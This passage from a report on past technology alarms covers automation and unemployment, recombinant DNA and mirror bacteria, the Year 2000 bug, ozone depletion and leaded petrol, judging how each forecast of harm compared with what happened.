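Total employment was slightly higher in 1850 than in 1820, but more than four-fifths of the handloom weavers were gone. The mills hired mostly women and young people, so the new jobs often went to other members of the weavers' families or to different families.

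### The Triple Revolution

Fears of mass unemployment returned in the 1930s, when about a quarter of American workers had no job and many people blamed machines. Wartime demand put nearly all of them back to work while the machines stayed in use, which suggests that the main problem had been a lack of spending.

By the early 1960s computers and automatic controls had revived the fear. President Kennedy said in 1962 that keeping everyone employed while machines replaced men was the major domestic challenge of the decade. He said the country would have to find 25,000 new jobs a week for ten years for displaced workers and new entrants together, which comes to 13 million jobs. Between 1962 and 1972 US employment rose by about 15 million, net of jobs lost.

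The boldest forecast came in March 1964, in a memorandum to President Johnson from the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of writers, academics and activists that included the chemist Linus Pauling. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee argued that such systems could produce almost without limit while needing less and less human labour. It thought this would break the link between work and income, on which most people depend, and proposed giving every family an adequate income as a right. *To get the whole world out of bed*, a hostile essay in Modern Age, summarises the forecast as increasingly high rates of permanent unemployment. The committee gave no date or figure that would allow the forecast to be checked.

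Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress that August. The New York Review of Books wrote that its task was to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". Its fourteen members included the economist Robert Solow and the sociologist Daniel Bell. *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission's report, concluded that technology eliminates jobs, not work. Productivity was growing faster than before the war, but the commission saw no sign that it was about to outrun the economy's capacity to create jobs.

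Round numbers illustrate the commission's reasoning. Suppose output per worker rises by 3 per cent a year and the labour force by 1.5 per cent. Spending then has to grow by about 4.5 per cent a year to keep unemployment steady. If it grows by only 3.5 per cent, roughly 1 per cent of the workforce joins the unemployed each year, and people may well blame the machines. Governments can close the gap by cutting taxes or spending more.

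Events supported this diagnosis. The federal government cut taxes in 1964 and soon began spending heavily on the war in Vietnam, and the economy grew by about 6 per cent a year from 1964 to 1966. Unemployment fell from about 5 per cent in August 1964 to 3.8 per cent when the commission reported in February 1966, according to Conversable Economist (2014). It rose above 10 per cent in the recession of the early 1980s but was back to its late-1960s low of 3.4 per cent in early 2023, with no upward trend over six decades of computer use.

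Critics at the time had a better argument than these totals suggest. Commentary's *Automation and the State* pointed out that output had recently grown by as much as 6 per cent a year without creating jobs for the displaced, the young and the unskilled. It doubted that mature industries such as cars and steel would ever sell enough to rehire the workers they had laid off. The memorandum's signers also complained that official unemployment figures left out people who had given up looking for work. Both groups were describing a real problem. The share of American men aged 25 to 54 who were working or looking for work fell from about 97 per cent in the mid-1960s to about 89 per cent by the early 2020s. Economists disagree about how much of this decline is due to technology, and so many women took jobs over the same period that total employment kept growing.

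Although the commission rejected the memorandum's forecast, it took individual losses seriously and agreed with part of the memorandum's remedy. It recommended a minimum family income, help with moving to find work, and public jobs for people whom private employers would not hire.

### The telephone operators

To find out whether people end up out of work when their jobs disappear, a researcher has to follow both the people who held the jobs and those who would have taken them later. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) did this for American telephone operators. In 1920 operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. The job employed about 4 per cent of young, white, American-born working women, and perhaps 15 per cent of those born around 1900 held it at some point. Over the next twenty years AT&T replaced most local operators with dial telephones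 and automatic switches in more than half of its network.

The switch happened one city at a time, so cities can be compared. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. If young women's employment had fallen in Lawrence after 1924 but not in Lowell, the dial system would be the likely cause. Feigenbaum and Gross made this kind of comparison across 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940. They left out larger cities, where the company usually converted one district at a time. City size largely determined which places switched first, so they allowed for separate trends in cities of different sizes.

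Following individual women was harder because most changed their surnames when they married. The researchers used family trees that amateur genealogists had put online to find more than 27,000 operators in the census ten years later. They compared these women with neighbours of similar age and background who had other jobs, and with operators in cities that had not yet changed over.

The operators over 25 suffered most. Ten years later they were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job than similar operators in cities without dial service. Among operators of all ages who were still working, those from dial cities had moved into occupations that paid 5 or 6 per cent less on average. A government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities found that 51 had work a year later, though many had been unemployed for a time and then earned less.

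Younger operators lost less, partly because few had planned to stay. Turnover reached 40 per cent a year, and a city's changeover took two or three years to prepare. At that rate, a company that stopped hiring permanent staff two years before the changeover would lose almost two-thirds of its operators without dismissing anyone. The women who remained would tend to be those who had made the job a career.

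Young women who reached working age after the change did much better. The number working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent almost at once, but the share with jobs hardly changed. More became typists, secretaries and waitresses. Much of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. But waitressing paid less, and the average pay level of young women's occupations fell by about 1 per cent.

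The best estimate of the change in young women's employment rate is an increase of 0.03 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9. The lost operator jobs equaled 0.66 points, so the employment figures alone cannot quite rule out that none were replaced. The growth in other occupations makes full or nearly full replacement much more likely. Recovery was weaker in manufacturing towns and during the Depression, which fits the commission's view that displaced workers depend on demand elsewhere in the economy.

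### Why averages hid the losses

On the five questions used for each case, the two forecasts did very differently:

| | Permanent mass unemployment | Ruin of a particular trade |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Unemployment fell within two years of the 1964 memorandum | Right within a few years for croppers, over decades for weavers |
| Size | Far too high | About right for croppers and weavers, too high for most young operators |
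| Form of harm | Mostly wrong, since pay and careers suffered more than total employment | Right about who would suffer, less so about the causes |
| Disruption | Too high for the workforce as a whole | Right for many older workers, some of whom never recovered |
| Effect of action | Higher government spending and tax cuts probably helped in the 1960s | Parliament refused most of what the workers asked for |

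A national average can rise while one trade collapses, because even a large trade is a small part of the economy. Handloom weavers made up about 4 per cent of the British workforce in 1821. If they had started on average pay and then lost two-thirds of it, the national average would have fallen by less than 3 per cent, and a 3 per cent raise for everyone else would have been enough to prevent that fall.

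Employment totals also don't show who holds the jobs. When a mill hired a girl of sixteen and a weaver of fifty lost his living, the total stayed the same. The weaver might not have counted as unemployed, since he could keep working longer hours for less money. An operator who gave up looking for work would not have counted as unemployed either. In a town with thirty operators over 25, the 7-point fall in their chance of having a job means about two fewer women with jobs, too few to show up in the town's employment rate.

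## Recombinant DNA and the Year 2000 bug, where harm was absent or prevented

Like Kennedy's forecast of twenty nuclear powers, the alarms about recombinant DNA and the Year 2000 bug are hard to judge because people acted on them. Experts warned of harm that had hardly begun, and people took costly precautions. Very little harm followed, either because the danger was small or because the precautions worked.

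One way to tell whether precautions prevented harm or there was little danger to begin with is to look at people who took no precautions. Suppose 1,000 factories own the same machine, and engineers warn that it may explode on a certain day. Nine hundred factories fit a new valve, 100 do nothing, and no machine explodes. If each unrepaired machine had a 10 per cent chance of exploding, the chance that all 100 would survive was about 1 in 38,000 (0.9^100), so the danger was almost certainly smaller than that. But if each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, all 100 would survive about 90 per cent of the time, so the comparison can't rule out a small danger. It also fails if someone else protected the factories that did nothing, such as a manufacturer that sent a mechanic to all 1,000.

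Researchers can also try to cause the harm on a small scale, or a government can drop the precautions and observe the results. If scientists understand the chain of causes well enough, they can calculate what would have happened if nobody had acted.

### Foreign genes in gut bacteria

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA at chosen points with one kind of enzyme and join the pieces with another. They could insert a gene from an animal or a virus into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and sometimes pass to one another. When they mixed these plasmids with bacteria, some of the bacteria took them up and copied the foreign gene every time they divided.

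The usual host for recombinant DNA was *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and settled in people's intestines. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* describes the fear that a common laboratory bacterium might become able to transmit cancer. Biologists also worried about giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics.

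In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the most worrying experiments. They said they had few data and were judging potential rather than demonstrated risks. They didn't predict when a disaster would happen or how many victims it would have, so their alarm was far more modest than the Air Staff's forecasts of 1937. Biologists widely observed the moratorium.

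The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24–27 February 1975 (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*). About 140 people attended, most of them biologists. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. These included physical precautions, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They continued to postpone a few kinds of experiment, including those with DNA from highly dangerous germs.

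In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for moderately risky experiments, and its biologists disagreed about whether it was safe. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings that summer and warned that scientists might create an incurable disease or even a monster. The city council asked for a temporary halt and appointed a panel of residents to study the question. After hearing evidence for months, the panel recommended allowing the work with some safeguards beyond the NIH's, which the council made law in February 1977.

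### Relaxing the rules

Researchers meanwhile investigated whether recombinant bacteria could cause epidemics. In 1975 British scientists had volunteers swallow K-12, the *E. coli* strain most commonly used in laboratories. After about fifty years in laboratories, it had lost much of its ability to compete in the gut, and it disappeared from the volunteers within days. Infectious disease specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that inserting a piece of foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into a strain that could cause epidemics.

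NIH scientists then attempted something close to the feared accident. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus. The experiment tested only one virus in one animal species, so it couldn't settle whether other inserted genes would be dangerous.

The NIH began to relax its rules in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Thousands of laboratories and many school classes have since put foreign genes into E. coli K-12 under ordinary conditions, and no known epidemic has resulted. This is the best evidence that the original danger was small, because if the precautions of 1976 had been preventing serious harm, that harm should have appeared when laboratories stopped taking them.

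The alarm about ordinary gene-splicing in weakened bacteria was probably false. The relaxation of the rules is much weaker evidence about the risks of experiments with dangerous germs, because laboratories continued to restrict those. The precautions did fairly little harm, delaying some research by a year or a few years.

The biologists at Asilomar did not underestimate long-run change. *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) predicted that the methods would revolutionize molecular biology and have significant practical uses, although there were none yet. In 1978 researchers got *E. coli*, the gut bacterium that had been feared, to make human insulin, and American regulators approved it as a medicine in 1982. Until then people with diabetes had relied on insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. Farmers began to plant engineered crops on a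 large scale in 1996 and were growing them on about 200 million hectares by the early 2020s. In 2012 biologists showed how to cut DNA at almost any chosen place with a method called CRISPR, and in late 2023 British and American regulators approved the first treatment based on it, for sickle-cell disease.

### Other biological dangers

Some later dangers took forms that the Asilomar rules did not address. In 1978 smallpox virus with no foreign genes escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a medical photographer. The Soviet Union secretly used genetic engineering to make germs for war despite having signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, a subject the Asilomar organisers had left off the agenda. In 2001 Australian researchers who wanted to make mice infertile added a mouse gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox, and found that the altered virus killed even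 some vaccinated mice. An inserted gene had accidentally made a microbe deadlier, as people had feared in 1974, although this microbe was a virus that already caused disease.

Scientists still disagree about whether the covid-19 pandemic began with infected animals or a laboratory accident. If it began with an accident, the general fear of microbes escaping from laboratories would look much better founded, though that still wouldn't show that the fear about E. coli K-12 was justified.

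In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues published the closest successor to the 1974 letter, *Confronting risks of mirror life*. They warned against making mirror bacteria, although some of them had worked towards that goal themselves. Nobody has made one. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all such molecules reversed, as *Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024) explains. Two of the signatories say in Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat* that such bacteria might be possible within 10 to 30 years and might resist many of the body's defences. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes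 of their molecules, which would be reversed in a mirror bacterium.

Unlike the gut bacteria of 1974, a mirror bacterium could be dangerous without a harmful gene, and it might infect animals and plants as well as people. Sceptics think it would starve, because most food also has a handedness. The signatories reply that some nutrients have none. Scientists can test parts of the argument safely, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror-image proteins. But an equivalent of the 1970s trials, in which researchers fed K-12 to volunteers, would require making mirror bacteria first, so scientists who heed the warning may never learn whether it was right.

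At the fiftieth anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, the organisers this time included biological weapons on the agenda, along with mirror organisms, artificial intelligence and the release of engineered organisms into the environment. Critics of the original meeting have long argued that it treated the subject as a technical question of laboratory safety for scientists to settle, and set aside questions about weapons, ethics and commerce. The biologists of 1975 studied one danger closely and correctly judged that they could manage it, but their success gave little protection against other dangers.

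### The two-digit year

The Year 2000 bug, or Y2K, arose because programmers in the 1960s stored years as two digits to save computer memory, which was expensive. A program that subtracted years to find someone's age would work in 1999, when a person born in 1934 was 99 − 34 = 65, but in 2000 it would calculate 00 − 34 = −34. In 1992 an infant class invited 104-year-old Mary Bandar of Winona, in the United States, to join because she was born in "88".

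In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017) describes several related faults. Some programs used the year 99 to mark the end of a file. Others did not treat 2000 as a leap year. Many personal computers would reset their clocks to 1980. Martyn Thomas had led the Y2K work of the consulting firm Deloitte & Touche, so he knew the repairs well but also had a stake in their reputation.

Programmers could expand every year to four digits, which was thorough but slow, because every program that exchanged data had to change at the same time. They could also use a "window" that treated, for example, 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This was cheaper but only postponed the problem.

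The frightening forecasts were about many systems failing at once. If power stations, telephones and banks all broke down on the same night, each failure would make the others harder to fix. The research firm Forrester predicted that 300 of the world's largest corporations would have serious failures in essential systems, according to Archives of IT, which collects the history of British computing. Some people stored food and water. The British group Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year.

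In July 1998, Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge University, estimated a 5 per cent chance that the Year 2000 bug would cause serious disruption across Britain, a 15 per cent chance of lesser but significant disruption, a 60 per cent chance of disruption through business failures abroad, and only a 20 per cent chance of no measurable damage to the economy. He wrote in *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999) that the possibility of chaos had helped persuade him to buy a secluded house with a wood stove and a well.

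The Commerce Department estimated that the United States spent about $100 billion on the Year 2000 bug. Thomas puts worldwide spending at $300 billion to $500 billion but warns that the evidence is poor. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, also gives the higher figure and attributes it to a *Newsweek* journalist.

### Failures before and after midnight

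The power stayed on, and most of the hundreds of faults that appeared were small. Eight hundred slot machines shut down in Delaware. A New York video shop charged a customer $91,250 for renting a film for 100 years, and a court in South Korea summoned 170 people to appear in 1900. A Pentagon system for processing satellite intelligence stopped for two and a half hours because of a botched repair.

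The worst failure in Britain was in a computer program at nine hospitals, which miscalculated the ages of pregnant women from January 2000. Because age affects the chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome, more than 150 women got the wrong test results, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The fault took longer to notice than others and came to light when a health visitor in Yorkshire saw an unusual number of babies with the condition.

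The number of Y2K failures is uncertain. Thomas lists reports of 15 nuclear reactors shutting down, while the Senate committee mentions faults at seven American nuclear plants, all minor and none in safety systems. The committee could not verify its list and noted that companies had no reason to publicise their mistakes. Its chairman, Robert Bennett, said that many people overseas had kept quiet out of embarrassment, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Unreported failures may have been common, although nobody could have hidden one as large as a national blackout.

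Tests before the deadline are better evidence, because they show what would have happened to a particular system without repair. In 1998 a Swedish utility set a reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. Chrysler set the clocks forward at a car plant and found that the security system would let nobody in or out. These faults were real, although an automatic reactor shutdown costs money rather than causing a meltdown. A simultaneous shutdown of many reactors in midwinter would have been more serious.

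Other tests found that such faults were rare. The food company Kraft checked 832 industrial controllers and found date problems in only three or four. The biggest error was about embedded chips, the small computers built into lifts, pumps and other equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999 experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of them to fail, but by the end of 1999 tests suggested 0.001 per cent. If the world had about 50 billion such chips, as the New York Review of Books had reported, the early rate would mean at least a billion failures and the later one about 500,000. Repairs can hardly explain that difference, since owners would have had to replace almost every faulty chip within a year.

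### Italy and the small firms

The economist John Quiggin, who had doubted the danger before the event, argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. His evidence in *The Y2K scare* (2005) comes mainly from people who did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the bug was. Many small firms and schools in richer countries also made few preparations. Neither Italy nor these organisations suffered much. Quiggin concludes that most organisations should have waited for things to break and then repaired them ("fix on failure"), with thorough checks only for systems that could not be allowed to stop.

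Anderson reached a similar view before the year 2000 began, which makes his evidence more valuable than hindsight. Cambridge University has more than 150 departments, colleges and institutes, which together resemble a large sample of small organisations. They listed and checked their systems, and found that some needed replacing and others needed software patches. But Anderson found no fault that would have seriously harmed the university if left until January. If an electronic door lock failed, for instance, someone could fit a metal one in half an hour.

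Italy did more to prepare than this account suggests. According to figures Thomas quotes from the UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), Italy spent about $97 per telephone line in 1999, and the United States spent $195. The Americans had started earlier, and one estimate puts their total at $134 billion, or about $780 per line. Even if Italy spent nothing before 1999, its total per line was about an eighth of the American one. Italy also had problems. Courthouse systems in Naples and Venice failed, and the central court in Bari accidentally erased its records for 1999.

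A stronger objection is that other people's repairs protected those who prepared little. Italian banks and British dentists used software and equipment from the same suppliers as everyone else, and a supplier that corrected a product for its most demanding customers usually corrected it for all of them. In Anderson's survey, some of the university's expensive scientific equipment would have failed without patches, which the manufacturers supplied in time. Similarly, an unvaccinated child may stay healthy because the other children at school are vaccinated, but this does not show that measles is harmless.

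Repairs also became cheaper for those who started late. In 1996 they cost $1 or $2 per line of code. Automatic tools later cut that to a few cents, although people had expected the price to rise above $4 as programmers grew scarce. At 3 cents a line, repairing a program of 10 million lines would cost $300,000, rather than $10 million to $20 million at 1996 prices. The Senate committee adds that multinational companies prepared their foreign branches, that countries did more work than expected in the last two months of 1999, and that many operators had staff ready to switch to manual control.

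Quiggin replies that if the danger lay in vast numbers of individual devices, sharing information could not have fixed them all. This is a good argument against the fear about embedded chips, but it does not apply to software that many customers share. He also notes that earlier leap years had caused no publicised trouble, so date faults were unlikely to be dangerous. But 1996 was a leap year, and on its last day a program at an aluminium plant failed when it counted a 366th day. The shutdown damaged equipment and delayed production. Thomas says the plant was in Australasia, and that staff at a sister plant in Tasmania prevented the same failure only because someone had warned them.

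The comparisons with Italy and small firms therefore show that one organisation could do little and come through safely while others did a lot, but not what would have happened if nobody had done anything. The most relevant systems for that question are the large, custom-built ones in banks and governments, which no outside supplier could patch. Anderson had worked at a bank whose main accounting package would have begun to fail 180 days before the millennium, starting with six-month deposits, and the bank eventually had to spend a great deal on repairs. The danger to such systems was real, and the work was necessary. The feared collapse of embedded systems was mostly a false alarm, and a good deal of the spending by small organisations was probably unnecessary. Nobody knows how much of the $300 billion or more spent in total was needed.

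The Year 2000 alarm had the most exact date of any in this report, although many faults appeared before or after midnight on 1 January 2000. The harm was much smaller than predicted. The alarm was partly right about the kind of harm, since computers did confuse centuries, but the people affected mostly got wrong bills and false test results rather than blackouts.

Managers had good reasons to overspend. Quiggin observes that someone who argued for waiting would get little credit if nothing broke and most of the blame if something did, while someone who paid for a full repair could always claim it had prevented a disaster. Managers in the United States also faced the threat of lawsuits. The people in the best position to judge the work had usually done it, ordered it or opposed it. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin found in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind and that almost no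 peer-reviewed research had weighed the costs and benefits.

### The ozone layer

Chemistry allows a much firmer answer for the ozone layer, the region of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage it. CFCs are so stable that they drift up intact until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, gives it up to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

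Molina and Rowland were right that CFCs would destroy ozone, but nobody foresaw that the first severe loss would occur over Antarctica. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone there was falling steeply every spring. This happens because chlorine reacts much faster on the surfaces of icy clouds. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments, governments phased out nearly all production of CFCs.

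Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a "world avoided" in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and their production grew by 3 per cent a year. The model linked chemical reactions to sunlight, temperature and winds. In the simulation, the world lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. Severe losses near the poles lasted all year rather than for a season.

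In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, ozone in the lower part of the layer over the tropics stayed roughly constant until about 2053, then fell almost to zero by 2058. Changes in the circulation had cooled the air there enough for the fast ozone-destroying reactions seen in the Antarctic to begin. By 2060, the strength of sunburning radiation in the northern mid-latitudes in summer had more than doubled. A gas that had accumulated for decades could thus have caused a collapse within five years, so a gradual change can cause sudden harm.

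Scientists can trust this counterfactual more than any guess about Y2K because they can measure the reactions in a laboratory. They can also run such a model with the CFCs that people actually released and compare the results with measured ozone. But according to *It's official*, a discussion of the study, the simulation left out the extra sea warming that the CFCs would have caused and some effects of stronger ultraviolet light on the lower atmosphere.

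The simulation's assumption about people is less realistic than its chemistry. Governments would probably not have let CFC production grow for nearly ninety years while ozone disappeared and skin cancer became more common. The simulation measures the danger if nobody ever acted, which is larger than the harm the Montreal Protocol itself prevented. Without the treaty, governments might have agreed on another one ten years later, though that was far from certain. Richard Stolarski, who co-wrote the study, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to work as well as it did.

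In 1999, companies could have set aside a random sample of unrepaired programs, run copies with the clock set forward to 2000, and published every failure. This would have shown how many programs needed repair, for a tiny fraction of what the repairs cost, though not how failures might spread from one company to another.

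## Leaded petrol and the motor car, where harm was underestimated

Governments acted on the warning about CFCs before most of the predicted harm had happened. In the 1920s, when few motorists had yet used leaded petrol, American health experts gave a similar warning about it, but they lost the argument. Other campaigners at the time objected to cars killing pedestrians, and they were right about the danger too, but the public got used to it.

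### A penny's worth of lead

Petrol in the early 1920s tended to burn unevenly in powerful engines, which made them "knock". In December 1921 Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors (GM) found that a little tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, stopped the knocking. A penny's worth treated a gallon, according to *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster* (Kovarik, 2005), and Midgley calculated that the business could earn $36 million a year. GM and its partners called the product "Ethyl", a name that didn't include the word "lead".

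Doctors had long known that lead was poisonous. In October 1922, four months before leaded petrol went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health". He thought lead dust would probably stay close to the ground on busy streets. Rosner and Markowitz (1985) report in *A 'gift of God'?* that a senior official opposed an investigation because it might take a year. They also report that when the Surgeon General, who headed the Service, asked the manufacturers about the risk, Midgley replied that they had no experimental data but expected the average street to contain too little lead to detect.

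GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust on animals. By August 1924 the contract gave the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and its partners had set up to sell the additive, the right to approve anything the Bureau wrote before it was published.

In late October 1924, five men died within days at a Standard Oil plant in Bayway, New Jersey, that made tetraethyl lead. Another 35 of the plant's 49 workers had tremors, hallucinations or other signs of severe poisoning. Reporters found earlier deaths at plants in Dayton, Ohio, and Deepwater, New Jersey. Kovarik's figures for the three sites add up to at least 19 deaths. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol.

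The Bureau of Mines published its findings the day after the fifth death and judged that the danger of lead building up in the streets was "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and a leading American authority on lead poisoning, pointed out that the researchers had kept the test animals' cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust accumulate.

### The conference of May 1925

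The Surgeon General called the companies and their critics to a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and argued that civilization depended on motor fuel, which lead would help to conserve. Many people then believed that oil was running out. GM had begun its research partly because it expected petrol to become scarce or very expensive within about 25 years, but drillers opened large new fields later in the decade. The companies were therefore using a premature alarm about oil to argue against warnings about lead that proved correct.

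The strongest critic was Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had turned down GM's offer to pay him to study the additive. He predicted that conditions would worsen "so gradually" and lead poisoning develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol "before the public and the government awaken to the situation". Doctors knew the stomach pains caused by swallowing lead, but Henderson thought inhaled lead produced different symptoms, which 999 out of 1,000 ordinary physicians would fail to recognise. Mielke, Gonzales and colleagues quote this warning in *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* (2022) and find that later measurements support his concern about inhaled lead.

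Henderson had been less accurate the previous October, in the week of the Bayway deaths. He told reporters that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue could release enough gas to cause "mania" among people nearby, but nothing of the kind happened. He briefly expected a sudden disaster, but his main argument was about slow poisoning.

Hamilton agreed with him at the conference. A company could control conditions inside a factory, she said, "but how are you going to control the whole country?" She thought the industry should look for another additive.

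The two sides disagreed mainly about the burden of proof. Henderson wanted companies to show that such a substance was harmless before they sold it. Most public health officials thought it unfair to ban leaded petrol without proof that it hurt the public. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department argued that 27 months of sales should have been long enough to produce some poisonings. Few people knew that he was also a paid consultant to Ethyl.

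Hayhurst's argument would have been reasonable if lead in exhaust had acted like the concentrated liquid at Bayway, which drove men who handled it mad within days. But Henderson's forecast also implied no sudden illness in the first few years, so the lack of it wasn't evidence against his forecast.

### The study of 252 men

The critics won a delay. Ethyl suspended sales, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee of university scientists, which had about seven months to reach a conclusion. It relied on a study of 252 men in Ohio:

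| Group | Men |
|---|---|
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 |
| Drivers using unleaded petrol | 36 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling leaded petrol | 57 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling unleaded petrol | 21 |
| Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 61 |

The researchers found some damage to red blood cells and a slight build-up of lead in the body, but no obvious lead poisoning among the drivers and garage workers. In January 1926 the committee reported that there were at present "no good grounds" for banning leaded petrol, and sales resumed.

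The study could have detected an illness that appeared in working men within about two years, but not one that took ten years or mainly affected children. The committee knew at least part of this and warned that widespread use might create very different conditions, and that longer exposure might lead to chronic diseases "of a less obvious character". It urged Congress to pay for further research under the Surgeon General, but that research did not take place.

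### Robert Kehoe's threshold

The industry paid for the research instead. Robert Kehoe, a professor at the University of Cincinnati, was also Ethyl's medical director. He justified the arrangement by saying the committee had found "no evidence of immediate danger to the public health". For the next forty years he and his colleagues did most of the research on lead and health that officials relied on. One Public Health Service official said it was extremely unusual in medicine for one small group to do nearly all the work on a subject.

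Kehoe found lead in everyone he tested, so he concluded that lead in the body was natural. He observed that people excreted lead as well as absorbing it, and inferred that the body could cope with it. He then gave volunteers measured doses for months or years to find the blood level at which a doctor could detect harm. He put that level at 80 micrograms per decilitre for adults and 60 for children. Most people had much less than that, so he concluded that the public was safe.

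The weak points were the comparison group and the threshold. If industry had already contaminated everyone, finding lead in everyone showed only that the contamination was widespread. A threshold based on visible symptoms missed damage too subtle for a doctor to see. Other scientists could have discovered both problems much earlier with government funding, though instruments that could measure small amounts of lead became widely available only in the late 1960s.

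Clair Patterson, a geochemist at Caltech, found the first problem by accident while using lead to estimate the age of the Earth. Lead from his surroundings kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead, and that earlier researchers had mistaken modern levels for natural ones. Kehoe reviewed the paper and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson lost research funding over his stand, but measurements of polar ice and seabed sediments later confirmed his conclusion.

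The psychiatrist Herbert Needleman studied whether lead harmed children below the threshold for obvious poisoning. Blood shows mainly recent exposure, so he and his colleagues collected milk teeth, which store lead for years, from about 2,500 schoolchildren. Children with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests and at school, although none had obvious lead poisoning. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* calls Needleman's 1979 result, which came 54 years after the conference, the earliest convincing evidence that fairly low exposure reduces IQ.

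### The phase-out

In the United States, leaded petrol began to disappear before that evidence existed, partly because the Clean Air Act of 1970 required large cuts in other exhaust pollutants. Car makers met the requirement with catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so new cars from the mid-1970s needed unleaded fuel. The Environmental Protection Agency separately ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol to protect health. Ethyl sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency did not have to prove actual harm before it regulated, which was close to the rule Henderson had wanted in 1925.

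The average gallon of American petrol contained 2.2 grams of lead in 1973. The limit was 0.1 grams by 1986, and the United States banned leaded petrol for road use in 1996. The average lead level in young children's blood fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. Manufacturers also removed lead from household paint and food cans over the same period, so petrol doesn't explain the whole fall. But blood lead levels also fell in many other countries as they gave up leaded petrol. In Shanghai, the share of children with levels above 10 micrograms per decilitre fell from 57.8 per cent in 1997, when the city began its phase-out, to 25.7 per cent a year later, according to *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy*.

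Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, and on 30 August the United Nations announced that its use on roads had ended worldwide. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel, and city soils still contain lead from old exhaust.

Historians disagree about how much it would have cost to heed Henderson and Hamilton. Kovarik finds that Midgley and his superiors knew of alternatives, including alcohol and benzene, while telling the public there were none. Standard Oil was already selling a benzene blend around Baltimore and Washington. Kovarik makes a convincing case that the industry's claim was false, but it is less clear that alternatives could have supplied the whole country as cheaply, because alcohol had to make up 10 to 20 per cent of the fuel to match a penny's worth of lead.

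### 824 million IQ points

In the best-known estimate of the harm, *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (2022), McFarland, Hauer and Reuben calculated that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, or 2.6 points per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, 5.9 points on average.

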